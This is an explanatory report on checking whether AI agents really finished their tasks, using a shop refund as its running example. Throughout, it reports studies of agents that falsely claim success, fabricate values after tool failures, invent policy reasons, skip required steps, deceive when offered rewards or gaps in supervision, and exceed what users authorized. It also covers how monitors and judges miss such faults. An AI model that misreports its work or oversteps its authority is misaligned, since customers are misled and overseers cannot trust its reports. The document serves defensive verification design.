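Microsoft compared this kind of check with weaker signals on tasks that agents carried out in a database. Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 trials failed a program's check of the final state. In about two thirds of those failures, the agent's last message still signalled that it had finished.

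Matching on the refund number also keeps the gate from mistaking someone else's refund for the agent's. If a colleague had refunded the $240 by hand that morning, a check on the amount alone would make that mistake. The read-back also works only if the outside system offers a way to look up the result. A mail server can confirm that it accepted a message but usually can't confirm that the customer read it.

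### Correct outcomes with faulty procedures

Reading the state back shows the run's outcome, but not whether the agent took the required steps. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how much this matters in *Beyond Task Completion*, using τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. A run can earn full marks if the agent leaves the database in the right state.

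Cao and colleagues at the travel technology company Amadeus ran three models four times on each task. They then gave GPT-5 the policy, the expected solution and the complete transcript, and asked it to look for six kinds of fault. Four concerned procedure: actions that broke policy, false statements about policy, mismatches between what the agent claimed to do and what it did, and misreported data. The other two were ignoring the customer's wishes and leaving a direct question unanswered. If a run earned full marks but had any of these faults, they called it a corrupt success.

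| Model | Retail, benchmark score | Retail, without faults | Airline, benchmark score | Airline, without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. Mistral beat Kimi in retail until Cao and colleagues removed the corrupt runs. No model completed more than 24% of the tasks without faults in all four attempts.

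In one airline case, a customer wanted the refund from a flight change as a certificate. When the airline's system rejected the certificate, Kimi switched to the customer's gift card without asking. The benchmark expected the gift card, so the run received full marks. A release gate that checked for an event showing the customer's consent to the payment method would not have found one.

An event check wouldn't have caught another of the corrupt successes. A customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member, and GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member. It then handed the case to a human with a summary calling her a Gold member. GPT-5 had looked up the right customer, and the database was correct.

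The 27–78% range includes several faults besides missed required checks, such as unanswered questions and invented departure times. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed 94–95% for each model. The GPT-5 judge therefore rarely raised false alarms there, but the review did not measure how many faults it missed. Some faults also came from the benchmark. In one run, the simulated customer confirmed a booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking it had promised. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow procedures better. Still, even the best of the three broke the rules in about a quarter of its successes, which is a good reason to check required steps separately from the outcome.

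### Verify-gated completion

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a working system in which agents can't declare their own tasks complete. Instead, an agent submits a completion claim with an evidence packet, which must list missing evidence as well as the evidence it has. A separate verifier then admits or withholds the claim.

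The verifier admits a claim only if it meets eleven conditions. The claim must declare the work fully done, the evidence must reach a set standard, someone must be responsible for the task, and the facts behind the claim must be current. There must also be no unresolved blocker, unanswered serious warning, unfinished recovery or veto. If any condition is false or unclear, the verifier blocks the claim. A blocked claim can return after repairs, but it needs a named person or agent to own the repair and a stated next action.

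The verifier can read the work but can't change it. If it could fix a faulty code change and then approve the result, the log would no longer distinguish checking from repairing, and nobody independent would have examined the fix. Agents also can't add a claim after an answer has gone out, because that would make it look as though the check came before the answer was released.

Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, or 99.5%, ended in success. This figure measures how often the verifier admitted a claim, not how often it was right to do so, and a gate that admitted every claim would score 100%.

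The figure counts only the checks that the system invoked. A task that skipped the gate isn't counted, and a task that the gate blocked and later admitted can be counted twice. Of the 1,801 events, 1,762 came from a single burst of reporting activity, and all but 17 came from tests, drills and other non-production work. Of the 17 production events, 9 were successes and 8 were blocks. The log records the same generic reason for the blocks, so it doesn't show whether the verifier was right to block them.

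Nguyen and Tran also can't calculate what share of tasks went through the gate, because their task records and event records don't match. Of the 69 production tasks they found, 11 had at least one verification event, including all four marked as completed. They present the work as a case study of an architecture and ran no comparison with an ungated system.

Nguyen and Tran also report results for a second checker, which is advisory and can't block anything. It flagged 518 of 2,044 samples as risky or blocked, and only two of those flags were correct, which shows how a gate can hold back too many outputs.

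### Where the evidence fails

An evidence event can show that a step ran without showing that it was done well. The agent might ask the policy service about a full-price item when the customer bought it in a sale, and get a correct answer to the wrong question. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), which links individual claims to passages in tool outputs, acknowledges that a formally valid receipt can still point to a passage that doesn't support the claim. The shop can reduce the problem by having the policy service take the item's details from the order instead of from the agent.

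Some checks can't fail, so passing them is no evidence that the output is sound. The team behind the platform in Shaikh and colleagues' study tests each guard by putting the original fault back and seeing whether the guard catches it. The team deleted two guards that no reintroduced fault could trigger. A "tests passed" event for a code change needs similar scrutiny if the agent wrote the tests.

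Missing events are harder to handle, because a gate that fails closed also withholds good replies. Shaikh and colleagues recorded twelve incidents in which the controls blocked correct work. In one, the final verifier required two records, one of them optional, from a run in a mode that produced neither. The run failed even though it had passed all its tests and another verifier had approved it. No action available to the agent would have created the records.

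Their platform now tests thirteen of its gates against work known to be correct and won't start if any gate rejects it. The shop could do the same with past refund runs that its staff have reviewed. The study covers one platform, and the platform's own team diagnosed the failures, so it can't show how common such blocks are elsewhere. But it suggests that a company should test its gate for wrongful holds as carefully as for wrongful releases.

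An agent with broad access, including a command line, could also falsify the log if the evidence events sit in a file it can edit. It could add a policy check that never took place or delete a denied refund. The agents in Shaikh and colleagues' study have only seven tools and no command line, so the platform can observe everything they do at the tool interface. A company that gives its agents more freedom has to keep the log and the signing keys on a system the agents can't reach.

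Tamper-evident logs guard against later changes, including changes by staff. A common method is to include in each record a fingerprint of the record before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the new event, H is the fingerprint function and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. If someone edits event 40, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one built into event 41. *Notarized Agents* describes a commercial product that links its signed receipts for tool calls this way.

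Someone who controls the whole log can still defeat the chain by editing event 40 and recomputing the fingerprints from there on, or by cutting off the last few events. Regularly depositing the latest fingerprint with an outside party makes such changes detectable for events recorded before the deposit. But a false event written by an authorized service can't be detected from any chain, and neither can an event that no service recorded. A log containing the lookup of order 7316 would still have an intact chain.

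### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has been substantially modified, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and let the organisations using it monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, the article lists minimum contents: the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Other articles of the Act require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases.

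These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

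An agent that handles ordinary shop refunds is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 12 probably wouldn't apply to it. An agent that decides on loans would need the logs, but they could satisfy Article 12 without signatures or a fingerprint chain. The article also doesn't require anyone to check the logs before a decision goes out.

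## What agents report after a tool call is denied or fails

An evidence event can establish that a tool ran, but the customer sees only the agent's reply, which may contradict the event. In the refund case, the tool executor denied the $240 refund and recorded the denial. If the agent then writes "Your refund of $240 is on its way", the reply is a false success, meaning the agent claims a task is done when the system's state shows it is not. How often agents write such replies depends heavily on what the tool returns.

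### Failures marked "ok"

Most tools return a status along with their data. A tool that times out usually returns "error". But a tool can also return "ok" with unusable data, for example when a permission filter has replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) compared these two situations.

They wrote 1,024 requests, each for a value held in a fictional business system, such as the balance of a bank account. The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to call the tool, which returned the same unusable result however often the model retried. A larger model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then sorted the answers into four kinds. For a balance that came back as "#Zx!!", the four kinds look like this:

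| Kind of answer | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The service returned an unreadable value, so there is no balance to give |
| Unfaithful refusal | It isn't able to access account balances (the tool exists to do exactly that) |
| Hedged answer | The balance appears to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is #Zx!! |

Sethi and colleagues counted fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest. "Dishonest" here describes the text and doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

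The main analysis covers the 688 requests that the tool should have been able to answer, according to its description. When the system prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's result, 14.10% of the answers were dishonest. Each row below covers 86 requests.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
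| Out-of-date information | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

A redacted value is in effect a denial that isn't labeled as one. Suppose the shop's executor answered the $240 request with the status "ok" and a blank refund number. The agent would have to infer that no refund exists. A gate that searched the log for errors would have the same problem, because the log would also show "ok". Sethi and colleagues suggest converting such results into plain errors before they reach the model. They didn't test this, but it would help the gate as much as the agent.

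The gate can't count on the agent to express doubt, either. Only one of 5,111 answers in the study was hedged.

None of the nine ready-made toolkits for building agents that Sethi and colleagues examined includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails. They tested the standard prompts of three, and the share of dishonest answers ranged from 12.06% with smolagents to 24.67% with CrewAI, although the CrewAI test followed a somewhat different procedure.

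### Partial data and permission denials

An agent with several tools can look for another way to finish the task when one of them fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, then made one tool fail in one of nine ways. Every task had a known correct answer and an alternative route to it. Four models completed 2,100 such runs: two versions of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

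| Fault | Correct answer | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

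One experiment tested whether the content of the tool's response was responsible for fabrication by keeping the point of failure the same and changing only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4, a better model, fabricated less often, in 5.5% of all its faulted runs, but still did so in 27.2% of those with partial data.

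Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers after a plain error under their main prompt, while Kaynar and colleagues found fabrication in 15.3% of runs after a permission denial. The tasks may explain the difference. Sethi's model had one tool and no other source of information, whereas Kaynar's agents could search for a substitute and build an answer from what they found.

Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, which helped only when the agents could see the fault. The instruction reduced fabrication after permission denials from 15% to 6%. With partial data, the rate went from 38% to 40%, since agents can't disclose a gap they haven't noticed.

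Partial data would also be hard for the gate to catch in the refund case. If the customer's order has three items and the order service returns two, the agent might offer too small a refund. The evidence event would show the right order and a successful lookup. The gate could catch the mistake only if the service also recorded that the order has three items.

### Visible errors under pressure

Apart from DeepSeek-V4, the models in these two studies are small or were already old at publication. Tests on newer models suggest that they may still reply dishonestly, even after a plain error, when the user or the prompt pushes for a result.

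In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. A fifth of the failures were permission denials. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of their replies; the rate was 25.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Among the three larger models, the rate was 85.0% when the user forced a choice between answers, also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure, and close to zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent.

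The tasks differed between kinds of request, so the study can't show that the wording caused the difference. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice, once neutrally and once with an added inducement such as a threat, a reward or a gap in supervision. When tools failed, they returned explicit error messages. A judge model, Claude Fable 5, then decided whether the agent had misrepresented what it knew.

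| Model | Deceptive, neutral prompt | Deceptive, with inducement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.9% | 27.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8% | 80.6% |

These figures are for tool-use tasks, and the table leaves out four of the nine models. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

Rewards led to the most deception in eight of the nine models. When Xu and colleagues combined all four kinds of inducement, Claude Opus 5 deceived less often than with a reward alone (19.3% against 58.7%) because it refused more of the tasks. A mild incentive may therefore be riskier than obvious encouragement to lie. A shop creates such a mild incentive when it tells its support agent to maximize resolved tickets.

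In one of the study's supervision gaps, the system checks only whether attachments are complete and accepts the agent's own review status. A release gate that relied on the agent's status field would have a similar gap.

A clear denial is still easier for a gate to handle than a disguised one. An agent under no pressure usually reports a clear denial, and if it doesn't, the denial is on record. A disguised denial can mislead the agent and leave no error for the gate to detect.

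### Invented policy reasons

An agent can also misreport why it failed. Suppose the support agent writes, "Our policy doesn't allow refunds above $100." The $100 limit applies to the agent, and a manager could approve the full $240. The agent doesn't claim that the refund went through, but the customer may give up on money the shop owes her.

Such inventions were rare in Sethi and colleagues' main analysis, at no more than 1.74% of answers under any prompt. An earlier study, *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026), suggests that the system prompt affects how often they occur. Singh had business tools return empty or malformed data with a success code. The models invented a policy or privacy reason in 1 of 396 replies, and in 15 of 380 when Singh added standard language about protecting privacy to the prompt. In one of those 15, a user asked for a patient's allergy history and the agent blamed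 "privacy and security protocols" that didn't exist. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3 versions, so the rates are out of date, but support agents commonly have privacy instructions in their prompts.

Singh proposed flagging replies that contain words such as "restricted" or "confidential" after a tool has returned nothing. This check would miss the $100 reply, which contains no such words, and could hold truthful replies at a company that actually has a privacy rule.

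A model asked to spot invented reasons needs information about what the tools can do. Some of Sethi and colleagues' requests were for values that the tool wasn't designed to supply, so an agent that refused on those grounds gave a true reason. Their judge labelled ten such refusals in a validation sample as unfaithful, and the human reviewer disagreed with all ten labels. In the refund case, the gate would need both the reason in the executor's denial record and the shop's refund policy to identify the false statement about the $100 limit.

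### Required status lines

Sethi and colleagues also tested a remedy. They instructed the model to begin its answer with the line "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The instruction lists what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results and redacted values. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 answers, 92 improved and one got worse.

Telling the model to verify the tool's result, without giving it a failure status to report, worked less well. Depending on the wording, 4.51% or 6.54% of answers were still dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering.

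The line is also easy for a program to read. When the model declared a failure, it was honest in the rest of the answer more than 99% of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated in 46–49% of cases, so a missing line would be a good reason to hold a reply. But a correct "FAILED" sometimes appeared above an invented explanation, so the gate would still have to check the text below it.

Zhu and colleagues had similar success with a longer form for reporting the status, evidence, limitation and next action. The form cut false successes from 22.8% to 0.8% and raised the share of useful replies from 74.9% to 98.8%. A general instruction to be honest cut false successes to 9.3%. The form combined new wording, new rules and a fixed layout, so the study can't show which of them made the difference.

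Neither study included tools that worked. A model that declared failure every time would have done very well in both, so the results don't show how many good replies such a form would spoil. The shop could find out by testing the form on past refunds that went through.

### Progress reports

A status line is still the agent's own account, and its accuracy can vary with the stage of the task. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) asked customer-service agents to end each message with one of four tags: needs information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They compared each tag with the state of the simulated system at that moment.

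Of eleven models tested on the full set of telecom tasks, four largely ignored the instruction, writing the tag in about 10% of messages or fewer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 did write it, and their tags were right more than 90% of the time before they acted and about 88% of the time once the task was complete. While work was under way, they were right in only 6–12% of messages. Most of the wrong tags named a stage the task had already passed.

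GPT-6 Astra had a different weakness. It tagged every message correctly while work was under way but only 48.1% of messages after completion, when it tended to describe finished work as unfinished. It also wrapped its tags in a data format that Wang and colleagues' parser rejected, so they had to remove the wrapper before scoring the tags. A gate with an equally strict parser would have held all of its replies.

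Reporting finished work as unfinished causes delay, but falsely claiming completion can mislead a customer. In a separate test with scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Across nine models, the share of reports that falsely claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

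The refund case combines the same two changes if the executor denies the payment and the shop passes the decision to a manager. The agent then has nothing left to do and may report the ticket as completed, although nobody has decided whether to refund the $240. A gate should therefore compare the status line with the executor's log and the manager's queue.

### A check on the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues built a check that compares an agent's answer with what its tools returned. It has four parts:

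1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to state its result again, and the code checks the new version.
3. **Recomputing.** For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the rows that the tools returned and rejects an answer that doesn't match. This runs before a grounding rejection, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
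4. **Drift.** A model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task. Its instructions tell it not to judge the numbers.

After a rejection, the agent gets a correction and one chance to resubmit, so a mistaken rejection doesn't have to cost a good answer.

An earlier version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. Kaynar and colleagues attribute this to asking the model to judge correctness when it had no way to verify it. The new version uses code for narrower tasks, such as adding up rows, and the code works the same way each time.

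With the new final check, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the improvement may have come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supervised the agent's steps after an error. The study didn't test the check without this supervision. The recomputing step also misread some tasks and rejected correct answers.

The check reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1% when data was partial, because recomputing a figure from the same incomplete rows gives the same wrong answer. The $32,000 revenue figure, for example, is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

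The check would also pass the false promise in the refund case, "Your refund of $240 is on its way," because it doesn't test whether the refund took place. The $240 appears in the order record, there is no calculation to redo, and the reply addresses the customer's question.

### Model judges and text classifiers

A company could instead have a second model read the whole run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested this on a sample of 295 runs from a collection of 9,876 recorded on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark that Cao and colleagues used. The agents came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and dealt with simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company.

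The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by phrases in the agent's last message, such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to", and counted 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The rest were unclear. A human reviewer who read the full runs confirmed 92 of 100 sampled false successes. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. It tended to reason that the action must have worked, without checking.

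False claims of success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. This independent check may have discouraged false claims, but only one domain had it, so other differences could explain the gap.

Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a judge gives each run a suspicion score s. If someone picks one false success and one real success at random, the AUROC is the probability that the judge finds the false one more suspicious:

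AUROC = P(s(false success) > s(real success))

Ties count as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

Advani tested five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several prompts each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's last message. Giving the model the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't improve on this. The judges did no better on the older AppWorld runs.

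The judges also treated honest reports of failure as more suspicious than false reports of success. Their AUROC for telling the two apart was between 0.18 and 0.30, much worse than guessing. A gate with such a judge would tend to hold "I was unable to issue this refund" and release a false promise of a refund.

Simple text classifiers scored about 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen in training. They count words and word pairs, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn from labelled runs which terms tend to accompany false success. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a model judge.

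Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is misleading because the two methods can't have flagged the same number of runs from the same set. If they had, the judge would have caught more false successes than the classifier, since its flags were correct slightly more often (58% against 50%). The judge's figures fit the small sample that the judges read. Excluding honest failures, almost half the runs in that sample were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the remaining runs would have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is better evidence for the classifier.

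When Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, a simple version recovered to 0.83. A shop would therefore need its own labelled runs, and probably new ones whenever it changed its model. Even then, the classifier would only detect wording that often goes with a false claim, and could not check whether a particular customer's refund exists. About half of its flags at the 10% setting were false alarms.

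The same failure occurs outside customer service. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlling robots wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts under three configurations.

### Comparing each statement with the record

Newer work suggests that models can judge a run much better if they have to support each finding with evidence. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe a checker called Sauron. It receives a list of requirements for a task, such as "the saved total matches the account data". One model investigates by making small queries to the log and the final state of the system. Each finding takes the form

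a = (x, t, ℓ)

where x is the claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is the exact place in the record that supports it. Code compares exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. A claim whose source doesn't exist is rejected automatically.

In one example, an assistant replied that it had updated a spending report. The report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data the assistant had retrieved totaled $1,832.48. Someone who read only the reply couldn't have noticed the difference.

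Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs of a personal assistant, for which people had judged whether 2,586 requirements were met. They used the F1 score to measure how well each method found the unmet requirements. F1 combines the share of unmet requirements that a method finds with the share of its findings that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Sauron scored 0.96 using GPT-5.6 Sol, while a judge that used the same model but read only the agent's response scored 0.65. Another method scored only 0.52 even though it had access to both the log and the final state, so access to the record isn't enough by itself. In another test, Sauron caught 97% of deliberately inserted faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of clean runs.

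These results qualify Advani's finding. His judges were older models that didn't have to cite anything to support their verdicts, so their poor scores don't show that a model can't do this work. But Sauron had about 26 requirements for each task, and the shop would have to write its own. Sauron also cost about $3 per run and took nearly two minutes per run when it checked them one at a time. That delay is acceptable for an email but slow for a live chat.

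A shop could apply the same approach to the sentences of a reply. Suppose that the executor has denied the $240 refund and nobody has passed the case to a manager:

| Statement in the reply | What the gate finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I've looked up your order" | An order lookup for the right order | Supported |
| "Your refund of $240 is on its way" | A denied call and no refund at the payment service | Contradicted |
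| "A colleague is reviewing the amount" | No case in the review queue | Contradicted |
| "Our policy doesn't allow refunds above $100" | A refund policy without such a limit | Contradicted |
| "The money will reach your bank by Friday" | No record that could confirm it | Undecidable |

The third verdict holds only if the review queue is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a claim that an agent had permission for all its emails. For one email, the server's log was complete and contained no permission, which contradicted the claim. For another, the server had lost its log for the relevant hour, so the absence of a recorded permission did not show that the agent lacked permission. Similarly, if the review queue were offline, the gate would have to mark the statement about a colleague as undecidable.

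The evidence must also cover the whole claim. Under *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, a person's approval of a payment of 500 can't support one of 12,000. By the same logic, the agent's authority to refund $100 can't support a statement that the shop has approved $240.

Checking each statement against the record doesn't catch omissions. The agent might write, "I've looked up your order and checked our refund policy. Thank you for your patience." Both steps are on record, so the reply passes, but the customer doesn't learn that the shop has refused the refund payment for now. To catch this, the gate must also require certain content, such as a plain statement that no refund has been issued.

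## How denied requests and open exceptions change the verdict

At 14:06 the tool executor refused the $240 refund. No money moved, and the agent received a message that the call had not gone through. The agent could still continue, as GitLab's documentation describes for an agent whose call a person has rejected, and it finished a reply at 14:11. The gate's rules must determine how much the earlier refusal should count against that reply.

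Broda's rule would hold the reply. But the rule treats a request that the agent should never have made the same as one that failed because a server was down, and it applies even if the refused request has nothing to do with the reply.

### Why a call didn't run

A call may not run because a policy forbids it, a person refuses it, nobody answers an approval request in time, or something breaks. The executor can treat these cases alike because the call doesn't run in any of them, but the gate must distinguish them because the cause determines which replies are true and what remedy is needed.

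When policy denies a request, such as the one for $240, the agent gets the same answer each time it asks. Only new authority, such as a supplemental grant after a manager's approval, changes that answer.

A person may reject a request because of something they know that no rule covers. A manager might reject a refund, for example, because she knows the customer's bank has already reversed the charge. On GitLab's platform, if an administrator requires approval for a tool, the user sees a card with the tool's name, a description of the action and buttons to approve or reject it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of that coding agent reject only 3% of permission requests, so a rejection probably reflects a real objection. If the agent later gets approval from another employee, the gate should hold the result until someone has seen both answers.

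An approval request that expires is different from one that is denied, because nobody has decided anything. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a control that can hold an otherwise permitted call until an outside decision arrives. If a refund request expires while the manager is at lunch, the refund doesn't go through, but a message saying "a manager has declined your refund" would be false.

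A technical failure means that the check itself didn't work. When Claude Code's request to the checking model fails, it shows a message that it "cannot determine the safety" of the action. Anthropic says this is usually temporary, so retrying makes sense. On GitLab's platform, a persistent error in the service that holds the rules leaves the agent with no tools.

Some systems treat an unanswered request the same as a denied one. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes software that runs an agent's tool calls outside the model and asks an external service for clearance. If the service doesn't answer in time, the software counts that as a denial. This is a safe way to run tools, but the log should still show that the service didn't answer.

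Whether the executor denies a call or pauses it also affects what the agent can truthfully write in its reply. *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, a Help Net Security interview with Gourab Basu of the software company meshIQ, includes a rule much like the shop's, in which refunds below $100 proceed automatically and larger ones pause until a person confirms them. Under Basu's rule, the agent could truthfully write that the $240 refund is awaiting approval. The shop's executor denies the call outright, so the same sentence is false until someone passes the request to a manager.

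A denial record that keeps these differences might look like this:

```
denial:          D-2207
run:             R-58812
request:         refund $240 for order 7361
effect class:    money or credit to a customer
kind:            policy
rule:            refunds of at most $100 in total
decided by:      tool executor
time:            14:06:40
can close it:    refund manager
status:          open
```

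### Three rules for a run with a denial

The simplest rule holds every result from a run in which a request was denied. It requires no judgement about the text, so a persuasive reply can't get around it. A denied request may also mean that the agent misunderstood the task or followed instructions an attacker had planted in the data it read, and either would make the rest of its work suspect. The rule would be practical for a bank whose payment agents almost never have a request denied, since few results would be held.

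The rule holds many replies when denials are common. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included a denial, according to Anthropic. Refund runs may differ from coding sessions, but at that rate a shop with 1,000 tickets a day would hold about 100 replies because of denials alone.

Some of those denials would be mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the mode behind these figures, in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If such mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in a run with n harmless calls would be

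1 − 0.996ⁿ

which comes to 18% for 50 calls and 33% for 100.

The number of denials also depends on how a company sets up its tools. GitLab lets administrators hide a forbidden tool from the agent. The agent then has no reason to request it, so the log usually contains no denial, even though the agent has the same permissions as one that requests the tool and is refused.

A gate could instead ignore denials, since a call that never ran changed nothing. Some designs treat them as a normal part of the work. *Sapien* (2026), a system that generates a policy for each task and checks every tool call against it, returns denials to the agent so it can correct itself. If the support agent asks for the customer's full purchase history, is refused, and answers correctly from the one order it may read, the refusal has no bearing on the reply. Ignoring denials works best when the result gets a strong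 check anyway, as when a code change has to pass an independent set of tests.

A gate that checks refunds shouldn't ignore denied requests. Agents sometimes report success after a denial, and the denial is the most direct evidence that such a report is false. A run without denials can still include actions the user didn't authorize. In a set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorized, auto mode, which uses a model to check the agent's actions, let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change but hadn't authorized it to overwrite the shared history.

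The remaining option is to hold a result only if it depends on what the executor refused. This rule would release the answer based on one order and stop the false promise of $240, and it suits the shop best. It is also the hardest to build, because someone has to define dependence precisely enough for software to test it.

### A test for dependence

For each open denial d, the gate can check the result against three conditions and hold it if any of them is true:

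- The result claims the effect that the executor refused in d.
- The result contains information that only the refused source could have supplied.
- Σ amount(c) > limit(k, t), where k is the effect class of d, t is its target, and the sum covers every executed call c with that class and target.

When a refund has been denied, the gate must distinguish a false claim that it went through ("Your refund has been processed") from a message that only mentions it ("I couldn't issue your refund"). A search for the word "refund" would flag both, so the gate needs either fixed wording or a model that compares each sentence with the record, as the checker built by Sanayei and colleagues does.

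A refused read returns no data, so if the reply still contains a value that the refused source holds, the agent either invented it or found it somewhere else, perhaps in an old copy. The gate can check whether a permitted read in the same run returned the value. If none did, it holds the result.

The sum includes cases where an agent is refused an action and then gets the same result with another tool it is allowed to use. To detect these cases, the gate needs a record of each tool's effect as well as its name. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the operator assigns every consequential tool an effect class, such as deletion, cancellation or resource creation. The system denies an action unless the user's request authorizes its class. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise ties approval to the capability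 an action needs, so the same rule applies to different ways of producing the same effect. The gate can reuse these classes when it reads the log at the end of a run.

The limit in the formula keeps the gate from holding ordinary work. After the $240 request is denied, the agent may still refund $100, because the grant allows that much in total. If the grant doesn't permit a class of effect, the limit for that class is zero and any such effect triggers a hold. A person's refusal should also lower the limit to zero for that ticket, even when the amount is normally within the agent's authority.

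The verdict depends partly on how broadly the shop defines its classes. If the class is "card refund", a payment by bank transfer won't count towards the limit. If it is "any change to the customer's account", correcting a misspelled name could trigger a hold. The target has to match too, because a refusal about one order shouldn't block a refund on another. Similarly, in the *Formal Policy Enforcement* design, consent to a kind of effect doesn't authorize it for every target.

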